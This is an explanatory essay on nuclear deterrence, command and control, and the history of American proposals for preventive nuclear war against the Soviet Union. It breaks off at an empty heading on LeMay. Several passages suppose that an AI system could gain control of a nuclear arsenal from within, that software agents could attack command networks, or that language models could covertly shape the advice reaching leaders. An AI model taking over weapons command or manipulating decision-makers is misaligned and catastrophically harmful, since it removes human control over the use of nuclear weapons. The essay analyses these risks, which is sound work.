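# Advanced AI, nuclear first strikes and the history of proposals for preventive nuclear war

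## How nuclear deterrence and nuclear command work

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a nuclear response. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and fear of retaliation limits what even the strongest of them can impose on the others. Advanced artificial intelligence might weaken that limit. Perhaps a state could use AI to strike a nuclear rival without suffering retaliation, or a small group or an AI system itself could gain control of an arsenal. The period after 1945 is relevant because the United States had first a monopoly on atomic weapons and then a large lead, and serious people urged it to start a preventive war. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects the balance of power to worsen, even though no enemy attack is imminent. The US government refused. Judging either those proposals or the new fears requires knowing what makes retaliation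 credible and how an order to retaliate gets from a leader to a weapon.

### The surviving second strike

A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, usually aimed at the enemy's ability to retaliate. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after suffering a nuclear attack. Deterrence depends far more on second-strike capability than on the number of warheads a state has. If the victim can still destroy the attacker's cities, the attack is suicidal however many warheads the attacker has.

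Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the balance of power between nuclear states matters less than which side cares more about the issue and will run the greater risk of escalation. The US economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the US government can press Russia only so far on matters that Russian leaders think vital. So a country's ability to retaliate after a first strike also limits how far others can coerce it by means short of war.

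*A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes a speech from the early nuclear age by General Curtis LeMay, who then commanded the US bomber force. LeMay thought that the popular idea of deterrence was fear for cities, but argued that professional soldiers were deterred by an enemy able to destroy their long-range nuclear forces. His plan listed 954 targets for immediate attack. But a force built to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces looks to the other side like preparation for a disarming strike, which is a first strike meant to destroy so much of the enemy's nuclear force that it cannot retaliate effectively.

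States protect their weapons from such a strike in several ways. Submarines are hard to find because seawater is almost opaque to radar, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and modern boats are so quiet that, according to Winter-Levy, they sometimes collide with one another. A US Navy study of the 1950s, which Burr also describes, concluded that only the nuclear-powered submarine offered "assurance of survival when deployed in small numbers". Russia and China have road-mobile launchers, essentially large trucks carrying a missile, which keep moving and can be hidden under netting or bridges or in tunnels. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, the public would not tolerate nuclear missiles on the highway.

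Missile silos cannot be hidden, but some may survive an attack because they are hardened and numerous, and the attacker must hit each one accurately. Bombers can leave their bases in a crisis, but they are easy to destroy on the ground. Russia had about 67 strategic bombers before 2025. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that it had about 60 after Ukrainian drone attacks that year, in *World nuclear forces*, the annual count of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

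A disarming strike is hard even when the attacker is likely to sink any given submarine. Suppose it must sink ten and has a 95 per cent chance against each. If the chances are independent, it sinks all ten with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives. To be 99 per cent sure of sinking all ten, it needs about a 99.9 per cent chance against each. The chances are not really independent, since a new sensor that finds one submarine may find the rest, and a flaw in the sensor may make the attacker miss them all. But even one surviving submarine could carry enough warheads for a devastating retaliation. Winter-Levy says that a submarine can carry as many as 200, while Kristensen and Korda estimate that American submarines each carry twenty missiles with four or five warheads apiece, or 80 to 100 in total.

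The nine states mix these methods differently, as Kristensen and Korda estimate for January 2026:

| State | Usable warheads | Submarines | Land-based missiles | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Yes | Silo and mobile | About 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 14 | 400, all in silos | 65 nuclear-capable bombers, plus fighters |
| China | 620 | 6 | Silo and mobile | Bombers |
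| France | 290 | Yes | None | About 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 4, at least one always on patrol | None | None at present |
| India | 190 | Small new fleet | Yes | Fighters |
| Pakistan | 170 | Under development | Yes | Fighters |
| Israel | 90 | Unconfirmed | Yes | Fighters |
| North Korea | 60 | Under development | Yes, its main force | None known |

The United States relies more on submarines than Russia does. It has about 970 of its roughly 1,670 deployed strategic warheads on them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has about 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. A technology that exposed missile silos and truck-mounted missiles but could not find submarines would therefore hurt Russia more than the United States. China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles, so its ability to retaliate also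 depends on having time to mount them.

### From warning to launch

A nuclear weapon that survives a first strike can be used to retaliate only if someone with authority can order its launch and the order reaches the forces that control it. Decapitation is an attack on leaders and their communications, meant to stop that order from being given or received.

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), which is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 is the people, sensors, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides what to do, and sends orders to its nuclear forces. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) compares NC3 to a nervous system and divides it into four parts: sensors, command posts,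 communications and the forces themselves. The American system has more than 250 components, some of them ordinary phone lines. It is used to monitor the situation, plan, make decisions, direct the forces and keep them ready.

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president can take advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

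A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes. Infrared satellites would detect the rocket's heat within minutes of liftoff. China's newer satellites, for example, can detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes, according to the US Defense Department. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then track the missile in mid-course.

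The next step is assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a rule called dual phenomenology, under which the warning system uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. An illusion or fault that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same time.

If the warning stands, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, who describe the attack and set out the options. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", with prepared war plans. The president picks one or, if there is time, asks for an alternative. He then proves his identity with codes from a card he carries and gives the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command,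 which runs the nuclear forces. Strategic Command sends coded messages to the silos, submarines and bombers. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2020), estimated that the war room would carry out the order in "a minute or so" and that the land-based missiles would fire in two minutes.

Some analysts estimate that, after these steps, the president has less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide if the missile comes from Russian territory. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about fifteen minutes, half the time. If detection and alert take four of those minutes and execution takes three, eight remain for assessment, conference and decision together. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness", with no provision for debate. A sudden massive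 attack is the hardest case, and leaders might have days to decide in a war that grew out of a regional conflict.

*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) contrasts the sprawling Cold War networks of the United States and Russia with China's simpler, newer one. India and Pakistan give nuclear decisions to committees led by their prime ministers and use fewer command hubs, located close to their political centres. Fewer hubs are easier to guard, but losing any one of them does more damage to the system.

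All nuclear command systems must meet two demands, which American planners call the always/never requirement. Weapons must always work when the president orders their use, whatever the conditions, and must never go off by accident or without that order. The two demands conflict. In 1948 President Truman kept atomic bombs in the hands of a civilian commission, over the objections of his defence chiefs, which served "never" at the expense of "always". By the end of the 1950s, President Eisenhower's government had shifted the balance towards "always" by adopting predelegation, authority given in advance to subordinates to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, so that a surprise attack could not prevent a response. Airborne command posts also serve "always", as do the aircraft that relay orders to submarines, which are hard to reach because seawater blocks most radio waves. The Soviet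 Union's partly automatic Perimeter system had the same purpose. Each of these backups adds another path by which an order can reach a weapon, and each path must be guarded against accidental or unauthorised use.

### Launch on warning and crisis stability

Launch on warning means retaliating when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. It appeals most to states with many missiles in silos, which they would otherwise lose. SIPRI estimates that states keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. China seems to be building a launch-on-warning capability, though it has a long-standing policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which it reaffirmed in November 2025. Launching on warning would be consistent with that policy only if the warning were true.

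Critics in the United States point out that the country received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one within the half hour would have started a nuclear war. Defenders answer that a president with the option to launch quickly can still wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. They add that an enemy who cannot rule out a prompt launch has more to fear. If only the weapons are considered, the critics have the stronger case, at least for the United States, because a president who loses every silo still has the submarines at sea. The stronger argument for launching quickly is that an attack might also degrade NC3, so a president who waits could end up with missiles and no way to send the order to launch them. The strength of that argument depends on how well NC3 would survive an attack, which experts dispute.

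The larger danger is a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by doing so. Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, weaken it. One missile with ten warheads can threaten ten silos. If each silo holds a missile with three warheads, the attacker uses ten warheads to destroy thirty, and the defender knows this and has a reason to fire early. If each silo holds only one warhead, as is now the case for land-based missiles in the United States, the attacker uses at least as many warheads as it destroys and no longer has that advantage.

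Doubt about whether a country's nuclear forces would survive an attack has the same effect, even if nobody attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led military AI projects, argues that if AI could reliably locate submarines or mobile launchers, a country could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate. That would give it a stronger incentive for pre-emption, which means striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. The incentive can arise even if the AI is less capable than the country believes.

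### What "overturning the nuclear balance" can mean

Lalwani and Winter-Levy list three ways to undermine a rival's second strike: destroying its arsenal, disabling its NC3, and building missile defences that stop whatever it fires back. Their list covers one state acting against another, so it omits the possibility that someone takes over an arsenal. For the use of AI, it is more helpful to distinguish between destroying a rival's forces, paralysing its command, and taking over command from within.

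If an attacker destroys the other side's nuclear forces, a lawful order to retaliate cannot be carried out. Missile defence serves the same purpose by intercepting warheads that the strike missed. Paralysing command leaves the weapons intact but prevents leaders from deciding to retaliate or stops their order from reaching the forces, which defeats the "always" half of the requirement. The effect may be temporary, so the attacker would have to be confident that it would last long enough.

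Taking over command from within defeats the "never" requirement. A person, a faction or an AI system gains the practical power to order or block a launch without any lawful right to do so, while the weapons, communication links and crews keep working as designed. Of the dangers described here, only this one is "coup-like". A small group could attempt it because it requires neither a fleet of sensors nor missiles of the group's own, and the target may be the group's own state. "From within" refers mainly to the use of the command system's own procedures, and less to the nationality of whoever uses them. Evidence about one of these dangers is little help in judging the others. For example, keeping a submarine perfectly hidden does not protect against a false order that its crew accepts.

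The AI at issue also comes in several kinds. Pattern-recognition software, which can pick out objects in images or faint signals in noise, can be used to find launchers and submarines and to assess warnings of attack. Language models, which produce and summarise text, can shape the intelligence and advice that reach a leader, perhaps without the leader knowing. Software agents, which carry out tasks across computer networks with little supervision, could be used to attack nuclear command or try to take it over. AI that speeds up weapons research is the hardest to assess, because it might lead to a sensor or weapon that nobody has thought of yet.

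It is not clear from public evidence how much of this is already in use in nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. A few months later, Kristensen and Korda thought AI clearly contributed to the development and operation of many such systems, though they assumed it was mostly used for support work such as predicting maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring. Saltini and colleagues go further and think it highly likely that the newest AI is already being integrated. They rely partly on Strategic Command's statements that AI will be central to modernising NC3, which are fair evidence of intent. They also cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them, which is much weaker evidence because those laboratories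 design and maintain warheads and do not run the command network.

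## The argument for striking while ahead

The argument for using a temporary lead to strike first is far older than nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy writes that historians have traced it in decisions for war over nearly three thousand years, and he sums it up as "better now than later". The argument was unusually sharp after 1945 because few people expected the American monopoly on atomic bombs to last.

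### Prevention, pre-emption and the conditional threat

*Striking First*, a 2006 RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, distinguishes preventive war from pre-emption by motive. A state pre-empts because it wants to strike first instead of second, and starts a preventive war because it wants to fight sooner instead of later. Leaders considering pre-emption must judge whether an enemy whose forces already exist has decided to attack. Those considering preventive war must forecast forces that do not yet exist, and they usually infer the enemy's intentions from a general theory about its leader or ideology. Pre-emption is very rare, and the study calls Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt and Syria arguably the only unambiguous case in a century.

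In a conditional threat of war, one state announces that it will attack another unless the other accepts a demand, such as international control of its atomic plants.

These definitions can be hard to apply to real cases. Attacking a rival that is building nuclear weapons is prevention, since no enemy attack is imminent, even if the rival is hostile and the weapons are nearly ready. But *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) quotes an official American report on the bombing of Japan which held that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" by building a force intended for America's destruction, so destroying that force would be defence. This argument is too broad, because the Soviet Union could have said the same about American bombers, and each side would then have had a standing right to attack the other.

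Attacking a rival that is fuelling missiles looks like pre-emption, but the rival may be running an exercise or getting ready because it fears an attack itself. The US Defense Department's definition of pre-emption requires "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack is imminent, which hardly any leader would have. *Striking First* finds this too narrow for most analysis and counts an attack as pre-emptive if the attacker thought an enemy attack was likely and wanted to strike first. By that definition, a leader who mistakes an exercise for an attack and strikes has still pre-empted.

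Sometimes a threat is distant but the chance to stop it is brief. Israel faced this situation before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, as did American leaders when they found Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. *Striking First* treats both as borderline cases between preemption and prevention. They are closer to prevention, because what was imminent was the loss of an opportunity. A state with a temporary lead always faces such a closing window, and its leaders can always describe it as an emergency.

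Bertrand Russell proposed after 1945 that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international controls on arms, and philosophers disagree about whether this ultimatum was a call for preventive war. Lackey argues in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* that it was. Perkins, in *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, calls it a conditional form of preventive war, less morally offensive than the unconditional kind, and points out that Russell thought the Soviets would probably comply. Blitz rejects the label in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* because the threat was meant to prevent war. The answer depends on whether the person making the threat is bluffing. Someone who would attack after a refusal has accepted preventive war as a possible outcome. Good odds of compliance may reduce the blame, but they don't change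 what the policy is.

Writers of the 1940s used these words loosely, so it is safer to classify their proposals by what would have triggered the attack than by what they called it. In 1947, as Gentile recounts, the board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini wanted the United States to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and to treat offensive measures as the only generally effective defence. In his covering letter to the president, the defence secretary used "retaliation" for an atomic attack meant to prevent a Soviet one. The loose usage continued in the US National Security Strategy of 2002, which used "preemption" for attacks on threats "before they are fully formed". According to Guertner, a former department chairman at the Army War College, "preventive war" is the more accurate legal term.

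### Five premises

Stated in full, the argument for a preventive strike has five premises:

1. The rival will acquire the weapon.
2. War with the rival will then be likely.
3. That war will be worse than a war now.
4. A strike now would work.
5. No agreement could remove the danger.

The usual objection to the premise that a rival will catch up is that forecasts of a rival's power are often wrong. German leaders in 1914 thought Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, but according to *Striking First*, they overestimated how fast it was growing. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly over a nuclear weapons programme that did not exist. Advocates of striking reply that forecasters also underestimate rivals, and that it is too late to correct that mistake once the rival is armed. The premise was true of the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

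The second premise is much weaker. In *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, Gavin recalls that around 1950 most responsible people expected a third world war, which never came. Deterrence may be the reason, but Gavin argues that nobody can establish this with confidence, because even the best methods of social science can't reliably explain why something did not happen. So an advocate can reply that the world was lucky, and Gavin finds the records of the Berlin and Cuban crises frightening to read. An advocate can also reply that the rival could use its new strength to extract concessions without attacking. But if the danger is a bad bargain, the advocate can no longer weigh the deaths in a future war against the deaths from a strike, and has to explain why avoiding the bargain is worth killing millions of people.

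Few would deny the third premise once both sides have large arsenals. But it undermines the second, because the more terrible a later war would be, the more reason both sides have to avoid it. Advocates can answer that fear of destruction restrains leaders who are choosing deliberately but does much less to prevent a war that starts by accident or through a false warning. The expected shift in power may also be temporary. Levy reports that British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's advantage to pass, and he considers this the critical reason they chose appeasement.

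Confidence that a strike would work often gets little scrutiny. Scott Silverstone notes in Military Strategy Magazine that when Hillary Clinton promised to use force if Iran pursued a nuclear weapon, there was no debate over whether an attack would solve the problem. *Striking First* argues that permanently removing a state's nuclear threat would generally require destroying its weapons and factories and replacing its government. Against any plausible future adversary, this would be much harder than the invasion of Iraq. Except in the most desperate circumstances, the attacker would also need to destroy every nuclear weapon the target already had. Levy adds that if the target could rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. One reply is that a delay is still worth having because the rival's government may change in the meantime, and that the attacker can strike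 again. But striking whenever the rival rebuilds would amount to a war with no planned end.

The fifth premise has the most careful theory behind it, though it seems the easiest to reject because two states facing a ruinous war have strong reasons to make a deal.

### Why a rising state cannot bind its future self

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon shows that this means, under broad conditions, that some settlement exists which both would prefer to fighting. One reason he gives for why rational governments sometimes fail to reach it is the commitment problem. A state may be unable to make a believable promise because it will later have both the power and the motive to break it, and no higher authority can enforce the promise.

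A numerical example illustrates the version in Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Two states divide benefits worth 1 each year, such as territory and its income. War permanently destroys a fifth of the benefits, and the winner takes the rest. The rising state would have a 20 per cent chance of winning a war this year and 70 per cent from next year on.

If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.8 probability of winning benefits worth 0.8 a year, so it expects $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ a year. If it waits, the rising state could expect $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ a year from a war and will accept no less than that in peace. That leaves the declining state 0.44 a year, so it attacks now if it cares enough about the future.

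Both states would do better with a permanent split of 0.75 to the declining state and 0.25 to the rising one than with a war this year, from which the rising state would expect only 0.16. But both governments know that the rising state could demand 0.56 next year. The most the rising state can do now is give up everything for one year, which would not make up for the declining state's smaller shares over the following decades. Neither state has misread the other, and the rising state may be sincere when it promises restraint.

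In general, let $\Delta$ be the increase in the rival's chance of winning and $d$ the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. For a sufficiently patient state, Powell's condition for preventive war is

$$\Delta(1-d) > d.$$

If war would permanently destroy a fifth of what is at stake ($d = 0.2$), a preventive attack is worthwhile in this model only if the rival's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half ($d = 0.5$), the chance would have to rise by more than 100 points, which is impossible, so no shift in power makes an attack worthwhile. Fearon's version treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, not a permanent one, so a patient enough state would fight over almost any shift. Which version fits better depends on whether the attacker could expect to recover from the war. An attack on a rival with no nuclear weapons is closer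 to Fearon's assumption, while a war between two nuclear powers is closer to Powell's.

Fearon's model also changes the usual account of the motive. The declining state strikes because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect an attack. In 1914, for instance, Russia might have wished to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed that the promise would hold once Russia had rearmed. Fearon does not think that preventive logic alone caused that war, and Levy knows of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself. States often decline without attacking, as Britain did when the United States overtook it.

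Pre-emption has the same structure. A state that forgoes the first strike gives its rival the chance to make it, which shifts power as growth does, but faster. Suppose striking first raises a state's chance of winning by $f$, waiting for the enemy's attack lowers it by $f$, and war destroys a share $d$ of what is in dispute. Powell shows that no peaceful division is stable if $2f(1-d) > d$. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. He doubts that this effect is ever large enough to cause war by itself, and thinks it more often leaves less room for settling other disputes.

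One way out of the commitment problem is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. Fearon reads the old European practice of compensation, in which states that gained territory allowed others matching gains, as an attempt to do this. Visibility also helps. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm rather than from economic growth. If rivals can see the arming perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If a state can arm in secret, its rivals may strike without conclusive evidence, sometimes at a state that is not arming. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, on the site Political Violence at a Glance, describes Debs and Monteiro's reading of the 2003 Iraq war as such a case.

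A third way is to learn more about what the rising state wants. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models a declining state that practises limited containment. In the model, containment reduces what a hostile rising state can gain by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. That evidence is good enough to avert preventive war even when the shift in power is large.

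The fifth premise is therefore too strong as stated. Promises alone will not remove the danger, but inspection, shared control of the weapon or partial containment might. Whether inspectors could see enough depends on the source of the new power. Progress in advanced AI may be harder to observe than a uranium plant, which is large and fixed.

### What the arithmetic depends on

A simple model compares the expected deaths from waiting and from striking. Let $w$ be the chance of a later war if nobody strikes, and $L$ the number of deaths in that war. Waiting then costs $wL$ on average. Let $C$ be the deaths that a strike would cause now, and $s$ the chance that it would prevent a later war that was otherwise coming. After a strike the chance of a later war is $(1-s)w$, so striking costs $C + (1-s)wL$. Striking is cheaper only if

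$$s \times w \times L > C.$$

Suppose the later war would kill 100 million people, the strike would kill 10 million, and $s$ is 0.5. Then $w$ must exceed $10/(0.5 \times 100) = 0.2$. Other values of $s$ and $C$ change the threshold a great deal:

| Chance that the strike prevents the war ($s$) | Required $w$ if the strike kills 10 million | Required $w$ if it kills 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | above 0.11 | above 0.22 |
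| 0.5 | above 0.20 | above 0.40 |
| 0.25 | above 0.40 | above 0.80 |
| 0.1 | never cheaper | never cheaper |

Planners can estimate $L$ and $C$ roughly by counting bombs and city populations, but they have no comparable way to estimate $w$ or $s$. If $s$ is 0.5 and a strike would kill 10 million people, an adviser who puts $w$ at 0.9 expects the strike to save 45 million lives, while one who puts $w$ at 0.1 expects it to save 5 million. Nobody could have shown in 1947 which adviser was right, and the peace that followed is not proof either, because an event with a 50 per cent chance fails to happen half the time. A strike that left a vengeful enemy with the means to rebuild could also make a later war more likely, in which case $s$ would be negative and no value of $w$ would justify the strike.

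The advocates' best reply is Levy's point that doing nothing is also a gamble. He cites psychological evidence that people take more risks when they face losses, so leaders of a declining state may find preventive war more attractive than one might expect. But a strike makes the first 10 million deaths certain in order to reduce a risk that nobody can measure. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. Mistakes are also unlikely to average out, because among leaders who face a rising rival, those who strike will tend to be the ones who most overestimate $w$ and $s$.

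In this model, an ultimatum can lead to far fewer expected deaths than either waiting or striking immediately. If $w = 0.4$ and $s = 0.5$, the expected toll is 40 million deaths from waiting and 30 million from an immediate strike. If the rival has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the demand, acceptance ends the danger, and refusal is followed by a strike, the expected toll is only $0.1 \times 30 = 3$ million. But the commitment problem is a reason to doubt that acceptance would end the danger, and an ultimatum gives the rival time to hide and disperse its forces, which lowers $s$. The threat may also be empty. If $w$ is only 0.1, the expected toll after a refusal is 15 million deaths from striking and 10 million from waiting, so a leader who believed the arithmetic would back down.

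The model also compares a strike only with doing nothing, but a government could build up its forces, find allies or negotiate, any of which might lower $w$. These options have costs too, and Powell notes that a state may prefer war if deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. The model also leaves out the possibility that the rival rebuilds. If it recovers in five years, the attacker faces the same choice again and may have to incur $C$ a second time, perhaps with fewer allies.

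The model also does not distinguish between the people who die. Suppose a government counts only its own citizens and allies, and expects to lose 1 million of them in a strike and 50 million in a later war. With $s$ at 0.5, the threshold for $w$ falls from 0.2 to 0.04. This calculation leaves out most of the people the strike would kill, who have the strongest complaint against it.

### Law and ethics

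The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the authority of the Security Council. *Striking First* gives a common reading of the law, under which a truly pre-emptive attack can count as self-defence but a preventive attack usually cannot. Some lawyers regard even pre-emption as illegal. Allies are also less likely to support a preventive attack that breaches the Charter, or to lend bases for it.

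The just-war tradition, the body of thought about when war is morally permissible, leads to a similar conclusion. It normally requires that the enemy has committed a wrong or is about to, and it requires other remedies to have run out. A state that is only growing stronger has wronged nobody, and there is still time to try something else. The tradition also forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, even in a war of self-defence, which rules out an atomic strike on cities.

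The philosopher Randall Dipert disagrees, arguing that some preventive wars are morally justified. He argues that people mostly object to them because the attacker can seldom be sure enough of what the other state will do. If he is right, imminence matters mainly as evidence that an attack is coming. Missiles about to launch are stronger evidence than a five-year plan to attack, but good enough proof of such a plan might also justify striking first.

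This is a serious argument, but it overlooks that imminence also shows that no time remains for other remedies, which better intelligence about a distant threat cannot show. Permission to attack on a confident forecast would also have to apply to every state, giving each more reason to fear its rivals and to pre-empt. Concern for the wider order may have influenced real decisions. Levy describes Silverstone's argument that Britain and France did not attack Germany in 1936 partly because they feared that even a successful preventive war would divide their publics and leave a postwar order that others saw as illegitimate. Levy thinks this explanation needs more evidence. He also rejects as too strong the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars, but finds it plausible that they are less free to do so than other states.

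An atomic strike on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s would have been hard to justify even by Dipert's standard. According to Gentile, early postwar American studies concluded that the Soviets would avoid a major conflict with the United States for several years, and that if war came, it would be because they had miscalculated the risks.

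## Who proposed preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union

Between 1945 and 1954, several American officers, one service secretary and a few famous intellectuals urged the West to attack the Soviet Union with atomic weapons, or at least to threaten to do so. Popular accounts tend to call all of them advocates of preventive war, though some meant pre-emption or a conditional threat. Later accounts also misdate several of the best-known quotations or leave out a clause.

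### Officers who wanted to redefine aggression

American planners after 1945 assumed that a war with the Soviet Union would be total. George Lincoln, who headed the Joint Strategic Plans Group, wrote in 1947 that it would be "the equivalent of an Armageddon" and that the United States had to count on using atomic weapons. The war plans of those years, such as Pincher and Broiler, opened with a fast atomic air offensive against Soviet industry. Airpower theorists added that since no defence could stop every bomber, it made sense to destroy enemy bombers before they took off. None of this was a proposal to start a war, because the plans could be held in reserve unless the Soviet Union attacked.

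In February 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, came a little closer to proposing preventive war. They worried that a surprise attack would leave American industry no time to convert to war production. So they wrote that the country must "recognize early that a war is practically at hand", since entering it early would bring important military advantages. This is an argument for pre-emption, or for joining a war early, rather than for preventive war, because it assumes that war is already close.

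The board that evaluated the Bikini atomic tests, known as Operation Crossroads, went further in its final report that December. It wanted a new definition of aggression and forces ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage, because it thought that atomic bombs, used together with biological and chemical weapons, could depopulate vast areas of the earth. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, headed the board. Its members included General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, who had warned in January that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise.

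The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the change. According to Gentile, they put brackets round the paragraphs on striking first so that Truman would read them carefully, and their covering letter called the matter a political decision for him to make. They said nothing against the idea. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, explained in his own letter that the bracketed passages called for legislation in which Congress would redefine aggression and "incipient attack". It would also make it the president's duty, after consulting his cabinet, to order an atomic strike to prevent or hinder an atomic attack on the United States.

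Gentile treats this as a proposal for preventive war, but it could also have been one for pre-emption, because Forrestal's letter left open how Congress would define an incipient attack. If the definition covered only bombers being readied for take-off, the law would have required pre-emption, whereas including the building of an atomic bomb would have required preventive war against the Soviet Union within about two years. The episode shows that a board under a civilian scientist could send such an idea to the president through the Joint Chiefs without any of them treating it as outlandish, although nobody in that chain asked Truman to attack anyone.

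Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had also served on the Crossroads board, was blunter. In a classified memorandum of 8 April 1948, he strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons. He was giving his own advice to the Navy General Board, an advisory body. He also hinted at a surprise attack with bacteria if evidence emerged that the Soviets intended to use biological weapons against the United States. That attack would have been closer to pre-emption, because it depended on evidence of what the enemy was about to do. In Gentile's account, Ofstie set no such condition on the atomic war, which makes him one of the few officers on record as favouring preventive war in the strict sense.

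Air force officers made similar arguments in their professional journal, the *Air University Quarterly Review*. In 1947 Dale Smith proposed that bombers fly one-way missions over the Soviet Union and wrote that in atomic war "the best defense is the first offense in force". A year later Colonel Matthew Deichelmann argued that the public should be "enlightened" about the dangers of the atomic age, so that the country's leaders would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack.

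Among officers, General Orvil Anderson made the case most persistently. He was the main author of the official report on the bombing of Japan that called the building of a hostile force "an overt act of war". As commandant of the Air War College from 1947, he taught a similar argument, that most of the bombers in an atomic attack on the United States would reach their targets, so the only real defence was to destroy the enemy's capacity to produce air power. This is a case for preventive war, although Anderson called it defence, because it applies as soon as the Soviet Union can build bombers, whether or not it has decided to attack.

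### Matthews and Anderson in 1950

The idea reached the public in August 1950, two months after North Korea invaded the South. In a speech at the Boston Navy Yard, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said the United States should declare itself willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech within days.

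Time's *Background For War* (1950), an article on the debate that followed, reports that Matthews asked the country to consider "instituting ... a war of aggression for peace". In Gentile's fuller version, the purpose of the war is to compel cooperation, and Matthews wanted the country to announce its willingness beforehand, which suggests a threat that the Soviets could escape by cooperating. Time's wording leaves out that condition. Even in Gentile's version, Matthews did not say what the Soviets would have to do or by when, so it is at best a very vague ultimatum.

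Days later a newspaper published an interview in which Anderson, who thought he was speaking off the record, said that if given the order he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". He thought he could explain to Christ, when he went up to him, that he had saved civilisation. In the longer version printed in History News Network's *Quote of the Day* (2006), he also spoke of immobilising a foe and preventing "his crime before it happened". Anderson set no terms that the Soviet Union could meet.

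Time doubted that Anderson could have done what he said. It took the "nests" to be bomb factories, and pointed out that he could hardly hope to find the bombs that the Soviets had already made and hidden, which it guessed numbered more than 10 and fewer than 60. If Time was right, Anderson was offering to stop the Soviet arsenal from growing by starting a war in which the Soviets could use the bombs they had.

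General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, removed Anderson the next day. Cillessen (1997), in *Embracing the Bomb*, a master's thesis based largely on the generals' papers, calls Anderson the commander of the Air University, but Gentile says he ran the Air War College, one of the university's schools. They also explain the removal slightly differently. Gentile says Vandenberg removed Anderson because he had openly challenged the policy of containing the Soviet Union and had terrified the public. Cillessen thinks the removal reflected a concern for American ethics, "or at least public opinion". Neither suggests that Vandenberg was surprised by Anderson's views, which Anderson had been expressing in lectures for three years.

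In a speech to radio news directors that November, Vandenberg rejected both pacifism and preventive war and called for a "middle way" of strong deterrence.

### LeMay and Project Control

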